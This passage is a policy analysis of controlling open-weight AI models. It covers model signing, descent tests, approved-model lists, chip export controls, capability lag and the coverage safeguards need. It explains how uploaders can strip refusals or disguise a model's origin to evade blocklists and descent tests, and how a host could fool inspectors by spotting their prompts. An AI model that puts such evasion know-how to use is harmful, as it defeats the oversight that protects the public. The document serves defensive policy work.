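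### Cryptographic signatures

To run such a check, a site needs evidence of a model's provenance, which is the record or proof of where it came from and what people have done to it. The most reliable kind is a cryptographic signature, which works in four steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file in the model. A hash is a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint.
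2. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a secret key that nobody else has.
3. The publisher releases the signature with the model.
4. Anyone who downloads the model recalculates the hashes and uses the publisher's public key to check them against the signature.

If the check succeeds, the downloader knows that the files are exactly those the key holder signed, because changing even one weight would make the hashes differ and the check fail. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a version in which the downloader checks the signature against a claimed identity that a login service confirms. This helps people who can't otherwise tell whose key it is.

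A signature doesn't show how a model behaves. The maker of a model stripped of its safeguards can give it a valid signature as easily as Google can sign Gemma. Fine-tuning, merging and compression all change a model's files, so a derivative can't inherit its parent's signature. A harmless compressed copy of Gemma therefore fails the check against Google's signature, just as a stripped copy does.

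Exact matching works poorly for a list of banned files. A hub could record the hash of every stripped model it deletes and block identical uploads, but an uploader could evade the block by changing one number in the model. The same sensitivity is an advantage for a list of approved files, because a file with any change no longer matches the list.

Hashes also help people who share and use stripped models. The peer-to-peer site advertises that its files are "checksum-verified", so a user can get a stripped model from a stranger and confirm that nobody has damaged it or slipped in something else.

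### Declared lineage

An uploader can declare which model a derivative came from, a link that a signature can't establish. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model and state whether the new one is a fine-tune, a merge or a compressed copy. A hub can follow these declarations from a compressed copy to a fine-tune and then to the original. It can also use them to find the declared descendants of a model that turns out to have a dangerous flaw.

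Makers of stripped models usually say which model they started from. 10a Labs could identify the base model for all but 6.3 per cent of the repositories it collected. Uploaders have a good reason to name it, since people search for a stripped version of a model they already know.

That reason would weaken if hubs started using the declarations to delete uploads. An uploader could leave the field blank or name a different parent, and a hub relying on the declaration wouldn't notice. Commercial developers sometimes don't disclose the parent model either, as happened with Cursor's Composer 2. Declared lineage can therefore help warn honest people about a problem with a parent model, but a hub can't rely on it to find models whose uploaders want to hide their origin.

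### Statistical tests of descent

A descent test compares how models behave, so it doesn't depend on what the uploader says. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the fact that a derivative usually continues text in much the same way as its parent. Their test needs only the ability to send prompts to each model:

1. The tester chooses many short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. A prompt such as "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".
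2. The tester gives the prompts to the suspect model, to its possible parent, and to several unrelated models that serve as controls.
3. For each prompt, the tester compares the first token that each model produces, and works out how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent and with each control.
4. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control, the tester concludes that it is a descendant.

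Suppose the tester uses 200 prompts, and unrelated models agree on 30 per cent of them. The suspect agrees with the possible parent on 45 per cent, which is 90 prompts instead of the expected 60. The standard error, which measures how much the agreement between unrelated models would vary by luck, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0324

The gap is then (0.45 − 0.30) ÷ 0.0324, or about 4.6 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tests.

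This assumes that the tester knows the 30 per cent exactly. If the figure comes from one control model on 200 prompts, it is uncertain too, and the gap shrinks to about 3.1 standard errors. That is still strong evidence about a single suspect. A tester who uses many controls has to set a stricter standard for each comparison, as Nikolić and colleagues do, because each one adds another chance of being misled by luck.

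Further training makes the suspect model less like its parent, so their agreement falls towards 30 per cent. Using more prompts can make up for this, as the table shows. The table assumes that the 30 per cent is known.

| Agreement with possible parent | Standard errors above chance, 200 prompts | Standard errors above chance, 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.6 | 17.9 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 12.0 |
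| 35% | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 32% | 0.6 | 2.4 |

But a more sensitive test also picks up similarities unrelated to descent. Two medical models from different companies may agree often because both were trained on the same journals. Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect when they tried their method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With up to 1,000 prompts, about 95 per cent of the parents it identified were correct. With more prompts, it found more of the true descendants but also made more false matches. At 3,000, it found 80 to 90 per cent of the descendants, and 90 to 95 per cent of its matches were correct.

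When the tester already suspected a particular parent, almost every match was right, which is encouraging for a hub that wants to find copies of one dangerous model. But accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, more than nine in ten matches in the more varied of the two collections were wrong. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, so the accuracy for a model like Kimi K3 is unknown.

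A model stripped of its refusals should be among the easier derivatives to trace. Its maker wants to remove only the refusals, so the model will probably continue an ordinary sentence much as its parent would. A merged model is harder to trace because it has several parents and may resemble each of them only weakly, and the test identifies at most one.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns dishonest uploaders. Nikolić and colleagues tested models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. They acknowledge that someone who knew about the test could deliberately disguise a model's outputs, but they leave that problem to others. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent may not hold when uploaders have a reason to hide a model's origin.

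*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that avoids the problem of shared training data by using the order in which the parent saw its training examples. Every example leaves some trace in a model, but later examples partly cover the traces of earlier ones. A derivative should therefore show stronger traces of the text that its parent saw late. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model has no reason to reflect that order, even if it learned from the same documents. However, the tester must know the order, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data. In practice the developer would have to run the test or give the order to a regulator.

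Neither test shows whether a derivative is dangerous. A copy of Gemma with its safety constraints removed and a Gemma fine-tuned to translate Portuguese both descend from Gemma, so a hub that knows the parent still has to test whether the new model keeps the baseline constraint.

### How far adoption has got

Signing has the most mature tools. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has led the work with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software in April 2025 that can sign models of any size or format. A common specification followed that June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way for organisations to check that models are authentic and comply with their policies.

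Nvidia now signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. According to OpenSSF, Google's hub Kaggle has worked on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, so publishers don't have to learn anything new. Automatic signing is probably the only way to get hobbyists to sign. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), an industry paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing.

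Hugging Face matters far more than either of these catalogues, and it may soon belong to Nvidia. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced an agreement in September 2026 to buy the hub for $12.9 billion. Nvidia could extend its signing system to the hub's more than 3 million models. But Huang also promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open models from every developer, so the hub seems unlikely to refuse unsigned or untested models unless the law requires it.

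No government appears to require developers to sign published weights, or hubs to check signatures. Yet some American rules, such as the order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies and the limits in the Senate's draft defence bill, depend on knowing a model's ancestry. An agency subject to such a rule can ask its suppliers which models they used. If it doubts the answer, it could run a descent test through the product, provided it can send ordinary prompts and see the replies.

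### Lists of approved models

Provenance is most useful for enforcement when a hub or host admits only tested models rather than searching for every stripped one. The tester signs a statement linking the results to the hashes of the files it examined. Before accepting a model, the hub or host recalculates the hashes and looks for a matching statement. A stripped copy won't match, however well disguised, so it would have to pass the tests itself to be admitted.

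The disadvantage is that a harmless fine-tune or compressed copy doesn't match either. Testing all 3 million models on Hugging Face would be infeasible. Testing the roughly 44,000 that account for nearly all downloads is more realistic, and the hub could compress approved models itself, so that nobody had to test copies made by strangers. Models outside the list could remain available with a warning, or only to logged-in users. Small developers would still object, with some justification, that an untested new model can't become popular if people have trouble finding it.

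Hosts could adopt such a list much more easily, because they choose which models to offer. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among the 529 on OpenRouter. Most hosts apparently have little interest in selling access to stripped models, so they would lose few customers by adopting a list. 10a Labs describes one exception, a company that paid the maker of a popular family of stripped models to build a model for its service. Hosts like this would need a legal duty to follow the list.

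A host might also claim to run an approved model and secretly run a stripped one. An inspector could check this without entering the data centre by sending prompts to the service and comparing the replies with the approved model's. Two copies of the same model should agree almost every time, so this is easier than recognising a distant descendant. The inspector would have to allow for small differences caused by compression and the host's settings. A host could still cheat by recognising the inspector's prompts and sending only those to the approved model, so it would help to make them look like ordinary requests.

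None of this affects someone who runs a stripped model at home, which doesn't require an internet connection (WYSU, 2026). The most common model size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion parameters, or around 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Approved lists would affect the largest models much more, because most people can use those only through a host.

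## How much do computing costs limit, and for how long?

Few people can run the largest models at home because the hardware is too expensive, and export controls also rely on hardware being expensive. But training, modifying and running a model cost very different amounts.

### Training, modifying and running

The earlier example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Real open-weight models are about this size. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V4-Pro, released in April 2026. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters.

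Fine-tuning the example model on 10 million tokens takes far less:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is 1.5 million times less than the original training.

For someone who wants to run a model, the first obstacle is usually memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, with 8 bits to a byte, they take up:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

This is 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 18 accelerators (AI chips) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The published file is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and would fill 20. The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing.

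Rental prices allow a rough comparison. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an index price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300. This chip is newer than the H100, has 288 gigabytes of memory and is roughly 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. The table assumes that 40 per cent of the chips' capacity goes to useful work in training and fine-tuning.

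| Task | What it takes | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the example model | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About $20 million |
| Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | About $13 |
| Running one copy of Kimi K3 | One server with eight B300s | About $58 an hour |

The training figure leaves out staff, experiments and failed runs. The fine-tuning figure covers only the arithmetic, but the machine also needs enough memory to hold the model. An analysis in 华尔街见闻 says that a system training K3 has to manage tens of terabytes of data, including corrections and intermediate results as well as the weights. That would fill hundreds of 80-gigabyte chips. A hobbyist would struggle to get that many, but a company could rent them for an afternoon. Everyone else could then download the resulting model.

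Chip controls can therefore affect who trains a large model and who offers one to the public. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the host Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Running all of them through a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, nearly as much as the training run. The true figure is lower, since many customers use smaller models, but a business on this scale still needs a large supply of chips.

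A single private copy is much harder to prevent. A criminal group could afford one at $58 an hour. A Chinese company could fit about 38 copies of K3 on rented chips while staying just under the November threshold. The company might not need American chips, since Huawei supported K3 on its own chips from the day Moonshot published the weights, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026).

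Chip controls hardly affect small models or the people who modify them. In one of the counts of stripped models described earlier, 41 per cent of entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

### How far open-weight models trail

Chip controls can at most delay when somebody publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous ability. The capability lag shows how long publication now takes, and so how long defenders have to prepare.

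In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

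AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack alone. Its main test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got as far, on average over ten runs, as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders, so neither result shows how a model would do against a well-protected company.

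Epoch AI's latest estimate of the lag is slightly longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

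In its most recent estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models in general ability by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to score higher than the closed one.

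### Why the estimates differ

Open-weight models trail closed models by different amounts on different skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had the cyber skills of a closed model from February 2026 but the overall ability of one from December 2025. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on visual and spatial reasoning questions about assembling furniture from photographs.

Developers can also tune their models to tests that everyone can see. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

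| Source | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Mixed, public tests | 4–6 months |
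| *How far behind are open models* | Mixed, private tests | 8–10 months |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills differ partly because people count from different dates. AISI counted from each open-weight model's release. Mantell and Stewart counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 was already out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it. Counted from its release, GLM-5.3 was at most about five and a half months behind GPT-5.4. The lag is shortest on the day a new open-weight model appears, then grows until the next one is released.

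A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Closed models had just improved quickly, and AISI warned in July that its figures couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly repeated it within months, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of the model.

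The true lag is probably longer than most of these estimates, because they can't include models that closed laboratories haven't released. Still, the published estimates are all under a year, and the value of export controls depends on whether they can lengthen the lag.

### The delays of November 2026

Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but didn't, according to sources cited by Reuters in The Business Times. The company then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One source said the new US limits on rented chips could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Cornelißen (2026) calculates in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027.

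Larger companies have reported problems too. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. A nine-month gap would be two to five months longer than AISI's July estimate for cyber skills.

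These reports are weak evidence about the November rule itself. It took effect only a week before Reuters described the delays, and data centres that already served Chinese companies were still in their grace period. GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The forecasts come from unnamed people, and the Moonshot forecast is about a complete loss of overseas computing, which hasn't happened. Older chip controls may have contributed, but nobody has shown by how much.

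In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is cheap because that model's developer has already paid for the experiments and training behind them.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest how much computing a developer can save by following the leaders. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's general index in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was less than six months older. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, roughly an eleventh of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the ratio could be well off. The ratio also does not show how much of the saving came from distillation and how much from better design.

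The November delays suggest that closed providers can make distillation harder. But a Chinese developer needs only one strong model that it can still query. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). To stop distillation, every leading provider would have to detect the customers doing it. Nobody can detect it if the stronger model has open weights, because the developer can run the model on its own machines.

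Distillation helps a developer follow others more cheaply, but it seems unlikely to put that developer ahead, because the imitating model learns mostly what the stronger model can already do. So it should shorten the developer's lag but not remove it.

### Rented and smuggled chips

The best-known accusation of smuggling concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Chinese firms. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with these chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He said Moonshot had broken export rules (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

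If Moonshot bought the servers through a smuggler, it evaded export controls. If it rented time on chips in Thailand, it may have used the gap that the November rule later narrowed, and whether that was illegal would depend on the details. The word "likely" also means that Moonshot may not have used any of these chips for K3.

Moonshot hasn't disclosed which chips it used for the main training run, how many, for how long or on how much text, 华尔街见闻 reports. The article estimates that Moonshot had thousands of chips equivalent to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but probably no large installation of the newest kind. According to Cornelißen, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3.

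Moonshot could have trained K3 without the newest chips. If it used about 15 trillion tokens, K3 needed roughly the same computing as the example model, and 3,000 H100s could finish that run in about three months. The experiments beforehand and the reinforcement learning afterwards would have taken additional computing. So Moonshot probably relied on overseas Nvidia chips to some extent, but the public evidence doesn't show that it trained K3 on banned ones.

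Intermediaries make such arrangements hard to trace. According to The Business Times, The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data centre. An official who checked only who operated the chips would not have seen Alibaba's name.

### Better algorithms

Developers also learn to get more from each chip. Moonshot said K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, measured by how much the model improved for a given amount of computing. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot attributed the gain to better training data, a design that uses a smaller share of the model for each token, and two changes to how the model handles long texts and passes information between layers.

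If developers made a gain of this size every year, after two and a half years they could produce a model as good as the example with a tenth of the computing. The training run would take about five weeks instead of nearly a year on a cluster just under the November threshold. A fixed threshold on chips would no longer do much to stop developers from training that model, though it could still make the next generation difficult to train.

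Better algorithms affect the lag less than this suggests, because American developers can use them too. If everyone becomes 2.5 times as efficient, the company with more chips stays ahead. But a given danger, such as help with a pathogen, depends on when someone can train and publish a sufficiently capable model, even if the best closed models have advanced further by then. Better algorithms bring that date forward for everybody.

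Chinese companies can also replace the missing chips with their own. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the controls restrict access in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips faster. If Chinese factories catch up, the controls will have caused a delay but also removed the influence they depended on.

### How soon a capability reaches cheaper hardware

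Once someone publishes a capable model, others work out how to get similar results from a smaller one. The best available estimate of this trend comes from Epoch AI, which found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

If that still holds, models that run at home would soon match those that need a data centre. Open-weight models reach a given level of cyber skill four to seven months after the best closed ones. A model that runs on a gaming computer would reach it five to eight months after the first open-weight model, or sooner. Controls on hosts and large clusters would then no longer cover that level of skill.

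GLM-5.4 suggests the trend may be continuing among larger models. At 4 bits per weight, its 750 billion parameters fit on five 80-gigabyte accelerators. If Z.ai is right that the model performs like one with two to three trillion parameters, the number of accelerators needed for that level of performance fell from as many as 18 to five within four months of K3's release. But Z.ai has an obvious reason to choose a flattering comparison.

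Prices have fallen as well. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, so these costs aren't directly comparable. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Some dangerous abilities may take longer to reach a home computer. A small model can store fewer facts, which matters for specialised virology, and long attacks require it to keep track of a plan over many steps. Epoch's trend is more than a year old and does not directly measure either ability.

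### What would show whether controls buy months or years

The November rule will get its first real test after 17 February 2027, when its grace period ends. If Moonshot still publishes Kimi K4 by mid-2027 and it matches closed models from about six months earlier, the rule will have caused very little delay. If the best Chinese open-weight model at the end of 2028 is no better than the closed models of late 2026, the controls will probably have helped to delay such models by more than a year.

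That comparison would require measuring the lag with private tests and one consistent method, counting from each model's release and reporting each skill separately. The tests would need regular additions, since Cloutier and colleagues warn that any fixed set of benchmarks is tied to a particular era and misrepresents the gap over time. Open-weight models from American companies would need a separate count, because a frontier release by Meta or OpenAI could close the gap without any failure of export controls.

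Separating the effect of chips from that of blocked distillation would be harder, since American restrictions on both tightened in the same months. Researchers could usefully compare a Chinese company that lost its overseas chips but could still distil a leading model with one that kept its chips but lost access to such models. Both companies would need to disclose their chips, computing time and training data, which Moonshot didn't do for K3. The clearest evidence against a delay of years would be a model close to the frontier that a Chinese developer had verifiably trained on Chinese chips alone.

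## What share of models must be covered?

Controls on computing may delay some developers but are unlikely to stop all of them from publishing capable models. A baseline constraint will probably always leave some models uncovered, so its value depends on how much harm people can do with those models. The potential harm is far greater from a pandemic weapon than from fraud.

### Coverage of models, of use and of capability

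Coverage of models counts every published model once, regardless of how many people use it. Coverage of use counts requests, users or tokens, so popular models weigh more. Coverage of capability depends on how capable the best model without the constraint is.

The share of models covered and the share of downloads covered can differ greatly. About 1.5 per cent of the models on Hugging Face account for more than 99 per cent of downloads, so a constraint that held only in those would cover nearly all downloads but hardly any models. Özcan and colleagues put the number of text-generation models on the hub at more than 200,000. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 models that they consider the foundation of the open-model ecosystem, which is less than 1 per cent of that total.

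Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how coverage of use can differ from coverage of capability. In one week of early December 2026, customers of the marketplace OpenRouter put 3.72 trillion tokens through it, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. The hosts could cover all of that use by running a guard model on every request. But a month earlier, anyone who accepted an uploader's conditions could download a stripped GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face. If the stripping did little damage to its capability, the best model outside the constraint was about as capable as the hosted GLM-5.3.

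### How much use goes to open-weight models

The best data come from gateways, services that pass each customer's requests to one of many models. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled about a third of tokens by late 2025, according to *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens. On Vercel's AI Gateway, they handled 56 per cent in August 2026, their first majority there, according to Kitson (2026) in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. In research, 44.0 per cent of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models used an open-weight one, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

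Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that the closed models of the top four American laboratories fell from 64 to 23 per cent of weekly tokens between January 2025 and July 2026. Use of those models still grew almost fortyfold over the same period, so total use must have grown about 110-fold. The remaining 77 per cent of tokens includes other companies' closed models as well as open-weight models.

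These figures probably overstate the open-weight share of all AI use. Gateways attract programmers who compare prices and can switch models by changing a line of code, whereas most people use a company's own app. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. Google alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 100 trillion a day, according to a company figure cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

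Gateway data also has an error in the other direction, because gateways can't count usage on people's own machines. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise", which seems fair.

A few hosts handle much of the visible use of open-weight models. Lambert follows three of them, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. Fireworks processes 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone, which is more than all the tokens processed through OpenRouter. Lambert expects the company's daily total to be well above 100 trillion. A guard model would be useful alongside customised models because it would still work if fine-tuning had weakened their refusals.

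Nobody can calculate from this what share of open-weight use a few hosts could cover. Amazon and Microsoft probably serve a lot of it too, but Lambert has not seen either company publish separate figures for open models. It is clearer that large models need hosts. Taboga recounts that after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model.

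Use is also concentrated among a few developers. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter processed about 147 trillion tokens in that week of early December, and two versions of one DeepSeek model accounted for 62 per cent of this. Alibaba leads in downloads. Its Qwen models had 942 million of the 2.04 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand had tracked by March 2026. In February, Qwen models had more than twice as many downloads as those of the next eight developers combined. Automated systems inflate these counts, especially for small models, but Alibaba's lead is large enough to remain even if the counts are quite inaccurate. If Alibaba alone adopted a shared safeguard, the safeguard would cover a very large share of downloads.

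### Harms that grow with the number of offenders

Fraud and sexual images of real people do harm roughly in proportion to how often they occur. A constraint that prevents half of this misuse therefore prevents roughly half of the harm, so it can be worth having even if it is incomplete.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how far partial coverage might go. Let c be the share of misuse that would take place on covered models if nobody switched, and s the share of blocked users who move to an uncovered model. If the safeguards always work and everyone misuses models equally often, then:

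remaining misuse = (1 − c) + c × s

The first term is the misuse that the constraint did not affect, and the second is the misuse that it blocked but that resumed elsewhere. With c at 0.9 and s at 0.2, the remainder is 0.1 + 0.18, or 28 per cent, whereas a regulator who ignored switching would expect 10 per cent.

| Coverage of misuse (c) | Nobody switches | 20% switch | 50% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
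| 50% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 99% | 1% | 20.8% | 50.5% |

Once coverage is high, making it harder to switch does more good than covering the last few models. At 90 per cent coverage, the remainder is 28 per cent. Raising coverage to 99 per cent reduces it to about 21 per cent, while halving the share who switch reduces it to 19 per cent and may be much easier. For example, a hub could make switching harder by keeping stripped models out of its search results, even if it couldn't find and delete every copy.

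The share of misuse that remains is likely to be higher than the table suggests, partly because people who intend to commit fraud have more reason than anyone else to start with an uncovered model. Suppose 90 per cent of ordinary use is on covered models but only 60 per cent of misuse is. If a fifth of blocked users switch to uncovered models, 52 per cent of the misuse remains.

Safeguards also fail. If they catch only 80 per cent of attempts on covered models, the original 28 per cent becomes 42 per cent.

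Finally, the users most willing to switch may also commit the most misuse. Suppose again that a fifth of blocked users switch, but this fifth includes the professional gangs and commits 60 per cent of the blocked misuse. The relevant value of s is then 0.6, and 64 per cent of the misuse remains.

There is little evidence on how many people switch. After Civitai banned models of real people, roughly one in seven of those models reappeared on Hugging Face, but that is weak evidence of how many users followed them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that applications increased once stripped models became easier to install, which suggests that inconvenience deters some people. A regulator would want to measure s directly, perhaps by asking hosts what happened to accounts they had blocked, but a host can't see where a former customer went. The starting level of misuse is also uncertain, since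 Bengio and colleagues find that such harms are well documented but systematic data on their prevalence is limited.

### Harms that need only one model

Someone planning a biological attack needs only one uncovered model, popular or not, as long as it is capable and they can get it. A constraint that holds in 95 per cent of models may therefore hardly hinder them.

Imagine that 20 developers can each publish a sufficiently dangerous model, and that each independently keeps the constraint with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one doesn't is therefore:

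1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

These numbers are also invented, but they show how quickly small risks add up. If each developer made the same choice twice a year, and every choice were independent, the chance of a gap within the year would be 87 per cent. To reduce the chance of a gap in a single round of 20 releases to 5 per cent, each developer would have to keep the constraint with probability 0.9974, failing about once in 390 releases.

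In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of problem a weakest-link public good. His example was a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the island is only as safe as that stretch, and anyone who builds higher gains nothing.

The comparison suggests that once a few large companies have good safeguards, a government would reduce this risk more by paying for tests and safety data at the least careful developer that can build a dangerous model. But the island's landowners have a strong reason to build walls as high as their neighbours', because a flood would ruin their own fields, whereas a developer that leaves out a constraint mostly endangers strangers. And once one developer leaves a gap, others can argue that their own releases add little risk, so they have less reason to pay for safeguards.

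The 64 per cent figure is correct only if developers' choices are independent, and they wouldn't be. Developers that obey the same law or train on the same safety data will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where either all 20 keep the constraint or none does, the chance of a gap falls to 5 per cent, but a failure would leave no models covered. Competition could also link their choices, since a developer that drops the constraint and wins customers gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

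The calculation also assumes that an attacker immediately finds the uncovered model, recognises it and can run it. Real attackers may never hear of the model, or may lack the hardware to run it. If only half of them would manage all three steps, the chance that a given attacker ends up with a usable model is 32 per cent. This improvement will shrink over time because uploaders advertise their models and attackers can tell each other what works.

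More than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face have published models with their refusals removed, and any one of them can undo a refusal that all 20 developers built in. For this kind of harm, an open-weight model should therefore count as covered only if the dangerous ability is missing and would be hard to put back. Refusing requests at release isn't enough. A closed model can count as covered because of its refusals and filters, provided that nobody steals the weights.

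### Only sufficiently capable models count

The share of models that must be covered also depends on marginal risk. An old model with its safeguards removed adds no danger if it gives worse advice than a textbook, however many people download it.

The average ability of the uncovered models is therefore a poor guide. Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100 on how much they help with a pathogen, and real danger begins at 70. In one case, 500 out of 1,000 models are uncovered and none of them scores above 50. In another, only one of the 1,000 is uncovered, but it scores 80. The second case is the dangerous one, even though 99.9 per cent of its models are covered.

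Near-complete coverage is more feasible when only models above a danger threshold must be covered. Nobody could hold all 3 million models on Hugging Face to a constraint on biological weapons, but only those above the threshold need it. If three developers could reach that level instead of 20, and each was still 95 per cent reliable, the chance of at least one gap would fall from 64 per cent to 14 per cent. That is still high for a harm that could kill millions of people, but a regulator can watch three companies far more closely than 20.

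The number of developers with models above any fixed capability level grows as others catch up. Mozilla points out that on one widely used index, the top four models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four had open weights. With open-weight models months behind closed ones, several open-weight developers could reach a dangerous level of capability within a year of the first closed model. A regulator that waited for the first dangerous open-weight model before arranging to cover these developers would have more of them to regulate, and at least one dangerous model whose weights it could never recall.

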